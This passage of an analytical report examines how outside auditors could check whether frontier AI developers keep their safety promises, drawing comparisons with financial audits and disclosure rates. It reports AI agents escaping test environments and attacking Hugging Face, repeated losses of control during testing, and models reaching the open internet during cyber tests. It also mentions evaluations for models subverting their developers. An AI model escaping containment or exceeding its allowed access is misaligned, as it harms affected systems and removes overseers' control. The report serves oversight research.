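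| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inside of key systems, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Months | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Everything inside all models, safety-related messages, authority to examine any decision | Several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
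| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so a release checklist marked "biological testing complete" might be enough. An AAL-2 auditor would look at the records behind the checklist and interview the testers. One sample conclusion for this level, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", is a compliance opinion on a single release. The auditor could still miss the four-day test if it sampled a different release or the developer had altered the records.

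Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 would be practical by mid-year with some investment, and that the two higher levels were not yet feasible. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of a developer's best-known product can be correct but still misleading if the company internally uses a riskier model with fewer safeguards.

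A high assurance level does not make up for a narrow opinion. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost certain that a developer had followed its safety framework even if that framework was far too permissive.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The argument over access became public in the autumn of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company.

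According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research was to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They would assess whether training had rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests could provoke such behavior, whether it had occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit, would spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire would study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work.

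These assignments could support parts of a safeguards opinion, but as announced, none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps the promises in its framework.

Critics said the access fell well short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* itself says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would seriously hamper a compliance review, because the people most likely to mention a shortened test are those who were present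 for it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

By early December, Apollo was complaining too. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to the public pressure during talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo. Its researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

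The public statements do not show what the two sides had agreed, and Chen's word "initial" is consistent with more access later. But if Meinke's description is right and nothing changes, Apollo cannot say whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because it can examine only one part of one model's training, which contains no evidence about that.

A financial auditor whose client restricts its work in this way must withdraw or publish a disclaimer. Apollo Research could do something similar, since according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Afterwards, a large public company would still owe investors an auditor's opinion by law, whereas OpenAI could let the pilot end.

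### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources, who were familiar with the talks, said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

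According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), which recounts a Reuters story, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that new ones need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it was asking only for the removal of secret details, not for a veto over entire reports.

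METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The November terms between OpenAI and Apollo would be a change from that. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

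Transluce has editorial control over its report and accepts no payment from OpenAI, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that the alignment tests worked well on the released models and badly on an internal one, the public would see only the results for the released models, while the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee would receive both sets.

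The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial secrets can include information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. A workable compromise would let the developer remove evidence, but never remove the conclusion or hide that something is missing. Apollo's terms come fairly close to this, unlike the ban on Transluce's internal-model results.

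### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

The evaluators had to negotiate these terms in each contract. Law and regulation set most of them in advance for auditors of public companies.

The PCAOB oversees accounting firms, and individual accountants need a license. Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program to change this. Financial auditors must also follow independence rules that restrict their financial ties to clients and the other services they may sell them. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI wrote them for its own assessors and also approves which Transluce employees may take part.

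In financial reporting, companies and their auditors use the same control framework and the same definition of a material weakness. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards for testing models makes AI assessors' results hard to compare. Inspection seems to have improved financial audits, but nobody inspects AI auditors' files. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

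Developers can also decline to take part. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

One objection to common standards is that they would soon be out of date. OpenAI points out that many evaluations once treated a model as a chatbot, with testers asking a question and judging the answer. Current models use tools and carry out long tasks, so the result also depends on the software around the model. An auditor bound by a standard written for chatbots might run a test that no longer measured the danger.

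Brundage and colleagues reply that the standard-setting body should be able to move as fast as the industry, and that an audit's conclusions should expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They also expect some requirements, such as independence and careful handling of secrets, to change little. In financial regulation, the PCAOB was quick to replace its first standard for control audits, doing so within about three years.

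The objection is strong against a fixed list of tests for a safeguards opinion, because even a quick standard-setter could fall behind. It is much weaker against a compliance opinion. The best way to test for biological risk may change every few months, but an auditor can use calendars, logs and interviews to establish whether the team had its promised two weeks, whatever test it ran. Standard-setters could therefore write the standards for evidence and independence first.

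### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

A developer may change nothing in response to a sound opinion. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluations of frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse and described a possible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

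The 86 percent includes every problem for which the developer did not publicly attribute a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, to the finding. It therefore includes any problems that developers fixed quietly. Companies have some reason to stay quiet, because crediting an outsider with a discovery admits that their own staff missed it. The share of problems without a fix could be far lower, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

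Governments did not often act on the adverse findings. The study found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

Audits of internal control do not guarantee that companies fix their controls either. Many exempt companies report ineffective controls year after year, but investors can see this because each company must publish a new conclusion annually. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up. For the four-day test, the simplest such mechanism would require next year's auditor to state whether the team got its two weeks.

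## How much underreporting to expect from AI developers

Until the first Illinois audits in 2028, people outside an AI developer will learn whether it keeps its safety promises mostly from the developer itself. The experience of public companies suggests that this information will be incomplete. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies that assess their own controls leave out some failures.
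2. The reasons they do so are not specific to accounting.
3. Those reasons also apply to AI developers.
4. So AI developers that report on their own compliance with their safety frameworks will leave out some failures too.

If the same causes of underreporting apply to AI developers and public companies, developers will omit something, but not necessarily as much as public companies do, because those causes can be stronger in one industry than in another.

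### How far the accounting evidence reaches

There is fairly good evidence that self-assessing companies omit some failures, but it comes from adjusted estimates. In the raw figures, companies exempt from attestation report more weaknesses. The evidence doesn't show that self-assessment is much worse than auditor attestation, since one calculation suggested that attestation would raise the disclosure rate by only 5 to 11 percentage points.

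The causes of underreporting seem general, since companies may fail to find a fault, rate it too mildly or choose not to report it whether or not the fault is in the accounts. But one common cause at exempt companies, having too few accountants, mostly affects small companies. The leading AI developers are closer in size to large accelerated filers, which all need an attestation, so nobody knows how candid such companies would be if they alone assessed their controls. If the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal, companies such as GE Vernova could provide a closer comparison.

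Whether AI developers share these causes is a question about the developers themselves, and several cases now bear on it.

### Departures that outsiders alleged

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that California's SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for most of these risks. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

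In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the models' system cards, which describe a developer's safety tests, did not mention the tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest cyber risk rating, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, assessments under the older policy do not cover loss of control.

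Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on the wording of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so it could argue that it never promised a published tier for every model. But it also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. If it published nothing about loss of control for these three models, it is hard to see how it kept that part of the promise. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI did the assessments and kept them private or never did them.

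*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber risk "high". The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

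OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but a developer that can decide what its promise means in the same document that reports on its compliance can easily report a breach as compliance.

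Anthropic has faced a similar dispute. Smith's *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP*, an AI-generated article based on a single LessWrong post, relays the claim that Anthropic gave large companies its model Claude Mythos Preview several weeks before publishing a required discussion of the model's risks. The alleged violation depends on whether that early access counted as public deployment. The post's author thought the delay had little effect on safety but suggested that Anthropic could not follow a checklist. The article includes no reply from Anthropic, so it is weak evidence.

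The most serious allegations are in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI later told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state accuses it of withholding the details. No court has tested these claims yet.

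The state based the suit on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A developer could therefore report everything SB 53 requires without disclosing an event of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself asked California in August to add rules to the law.

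### Failures that developers disclosed

Anthropic has published more about its own failures than outsiders could have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the main disclosure in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so no reviewer received any warning.

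Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. Most of those it flagged came from the company's teams or from contractors trying to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

The gap was still open, and Anthropic had not found it, when the company published its first risk report in February 2026. The report rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low, but the company had not considered the contractors' platforms. It has since changed that rating to low. Nothing suggests that the report was dishonest, but readers had no way to know that it was incomplete.

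Anthropic also found four cases in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic noticed the first three cases only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, U.S. Rep. Casar's office asked whether there were any others. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (The Next Web) reports that a fourth case, from January, came to light in August.

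An earlier disclosure shows how a developer rates its own shortfalls. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists several from the first year of its framework, which the company disclosed in October 2024. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but no outsider made the judgment. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

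The table separates who first noticed each problem from who told the public. Some of these problems are failures of safeguards and not necessarily broken promises.

| Problem | Who noticed it | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Midas Project | Midas Project |
| Alleged missing risk tiers for three OpenAI models | Midas Project | Midas Project |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, among others |
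| Filters off on Anthropic's contractor platforms | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Contractors' unauthorized use of Anthropic's models | Someone outside, who sent a tip | Anthropic |
| Claude models on the open internet during tests | Anthropic, after events at OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's late or incomplete tests | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Outsiders noticed what they could read in published documents, what happened to their own systems, or what somebody passed on to them. They probably would not have noticed that the hypothetical developer promised two weeks of biological-weapons testing but gave its team four days. The table would not include a broken promise that left no trace outside the company and that the developer did not disclose, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from the table.

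The cases do support the premise that AI developers share some of the causes of underreporting. The evidence is strongest for failures that nobody found in time. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a plausible example of a developer rating a problem too mildly, although OpenAI may have been right. There is less evidence of deliberate concealment, and it consists mainly of California's unproven claim that OpenAI withheld details from investigators.

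### What might happen to a broken promise

The developer's report could leave out the four-day test for any of three reasons. The employee who compiles the report might see "biological testing complete" on a checklist and never compare the dates with the framework. Or the head of testing might know the test ran ten days short but decide that better software made four days as good as two weeks. If she does call it a breach, the executives might still publish only the reassuring result, since SB 53 does not require a yearly statement of compliance.

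The disclosure rate is the share of broken promises that get through all three steps. The table shows three sets of invented assumptions.

| Developer | Someone finds the breach | Staff rate it as a breach | Executives report it | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks precise promises, and its executives favor candor | 90% | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| Tracks some promises, but the wording leaves room for argument | 70% | 60% | 70% | 29% |
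| Tracks nothing, writes vaguely and fears embarrassment | 50% | 40% | 40% | 8% |

No percentage from accounting applies directly to AI developers. The rates estimated for public companies depend on a shared legal definition of a material weakness and on auditors who at least check the accounts. The range from 8 to 77 percent shows how much the answer depends on facts about each developer that outsiders do not have, and is not an estimate of underreporting.

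The rate also determines how much a reader can learn from a report that admits no breach. If *b* is the share of releases that involve a broken promise and *d* is the disclosure rate, then:

chance of a hidden breach = *b* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *b* × *d*)

Suppose half of all releases involve a broken promise. If developers disclose 77 percent of these breaches, a report with no admitted breach lowers the chance that there was one from 50 percent to 19 percent. If they disclose 29 percent, the chance falls only to 42 percent, and if they disclose 8 percent, it falls only to 48 percent.

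### Reasons to expect more underreporting

Unlike public companies, AI developers can rewrite the criteria they report against. Anthropic published four versions of its framework between February and May 2026. Some changes added oversight. One let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request an outside review of the risk reports.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company reported that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better, and it may be right, but the reported result would have been different under the old wording. Mowshowitz expects developers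 to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing one.

Many promises are also too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer broke them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so much of the vagueness seems avoidable.

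The study shows where promises would be hard for an auditor to check, but it does not count how many could be checked, and these scores do not measure that share. All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as important as pausing development. Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear explanation.

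Several frameworks have changed since the study, but it suggests that auditors would often have trouble deciding what counts as a breach. Vague promises also make underreporting harder to define. A developer that makes them can appear fully compliant because it has no breaches to report.

Finally, AI has no close equivalent of a restatement. If a company records an invented sale, no payment arrives, and someone may eventually ask where the money is. A developer that cuts a safety test short may never be questioned, because most models released after a poor test will not cause a disaster. Anthropic's correction of its February rating resembled a restatement, but no accounting rule or missing payment forced the company to review it.

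### Reasons to expect less

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and many people watch them, whereas hardly anyone closely reads the management report of a small exempt company. In August 2026 the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its agents' break-ins. Groups such as the Midas Project compare each system card with the developer's promises.

Some developers also ask outsiders to examine their reports. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. A second METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted that review but did neither. A review based only on a developer's report can expose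 a weak argument, but it is unlikely to reveal a shortened test that the report does not mention.

Employees can reveal what documents leave out. SB 53 protects those who report violations, and Anthropic expanded its own channels for reporting noncompliance in February 2026. Anthropic also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help with unclear cases.

Many people join these companies because they care about safety, and some speak up even when it is uncomfortable. In October 2025, after Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He prefaced the remark by saying it was possibly a risk to his whole career (Fortune, 2025). A more junior employee who knew about the four-day test might stay quiet.

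California's penalties can both discourage and encourage underreporting. The state can fine a developer for misleading the public about its compliance, but it can also fine a developer for breaking its framework, so an honest admission gives the attorney general evidence of a violation. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control soon appeared in the state's complaint. Other developers might decide to control their agents better, or to avoid counting how often they lose control of them.

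Anthropic's disclosures are the best evidence that a developer will sometimes report embarrassing failures anyway. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports, wrote that the company had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. But The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards, so Anthropic's disclosures are poor evidence of how much other developers would report.

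Public attention and concerned employees are probably most effective at preventing developers from deliberately concealing serious events. They are less effective against faults that nobody looks for, or promises that the developer interprets in its own favor. The most likely omissions are therefore internal failures like the four-day test, which the developer may miss or decide not to count.

### Data that would measure the disclosure rate

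The Illinois audits could provide the first direct measure. If a developer states in writing which promises it broke before the auditor starts work, then:

estimated disclosure rate = breaches the auditor found that the developer had already reported / all breaches the auditor found

If auditors found 10 breaches and developers had already reported 4 of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 40 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, even if the breaches were independent. If developers had reported 20 of 50, the range would narrow to about 26 to 55 percent, but a handful of developers may take several years to accumulate 50 breaches.

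Illinois does not require developers to publish a statement of compliance before the audit. If a developer wrote one only after the auditor had shared its findings, the statement would look more complete than the developer's own work had been.

Two biases would remain. Auditors may start from the developer's own list of problems and so find reported breaches more easily than hidden ones, which would make the estimated reporting rate too high. Developers may also become more candid because they expect an audit, and the result would then be weak evidence of how they behave without one. To reduce the second bias, auditors could examine a sample of releases from 2026 and 2027, before the requirement began, and compare their findings with what the developers published at the time.

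Before 2028, developers could publish how many possible breaches employees reported each year and how many the company judged to be real. An outside reviewer could rate a random sample of these reports without seeing the company's judgments. This would show whether developers judge their own breaches more leniently than an outsider does, but it would not reveal faults that nobody noticed.
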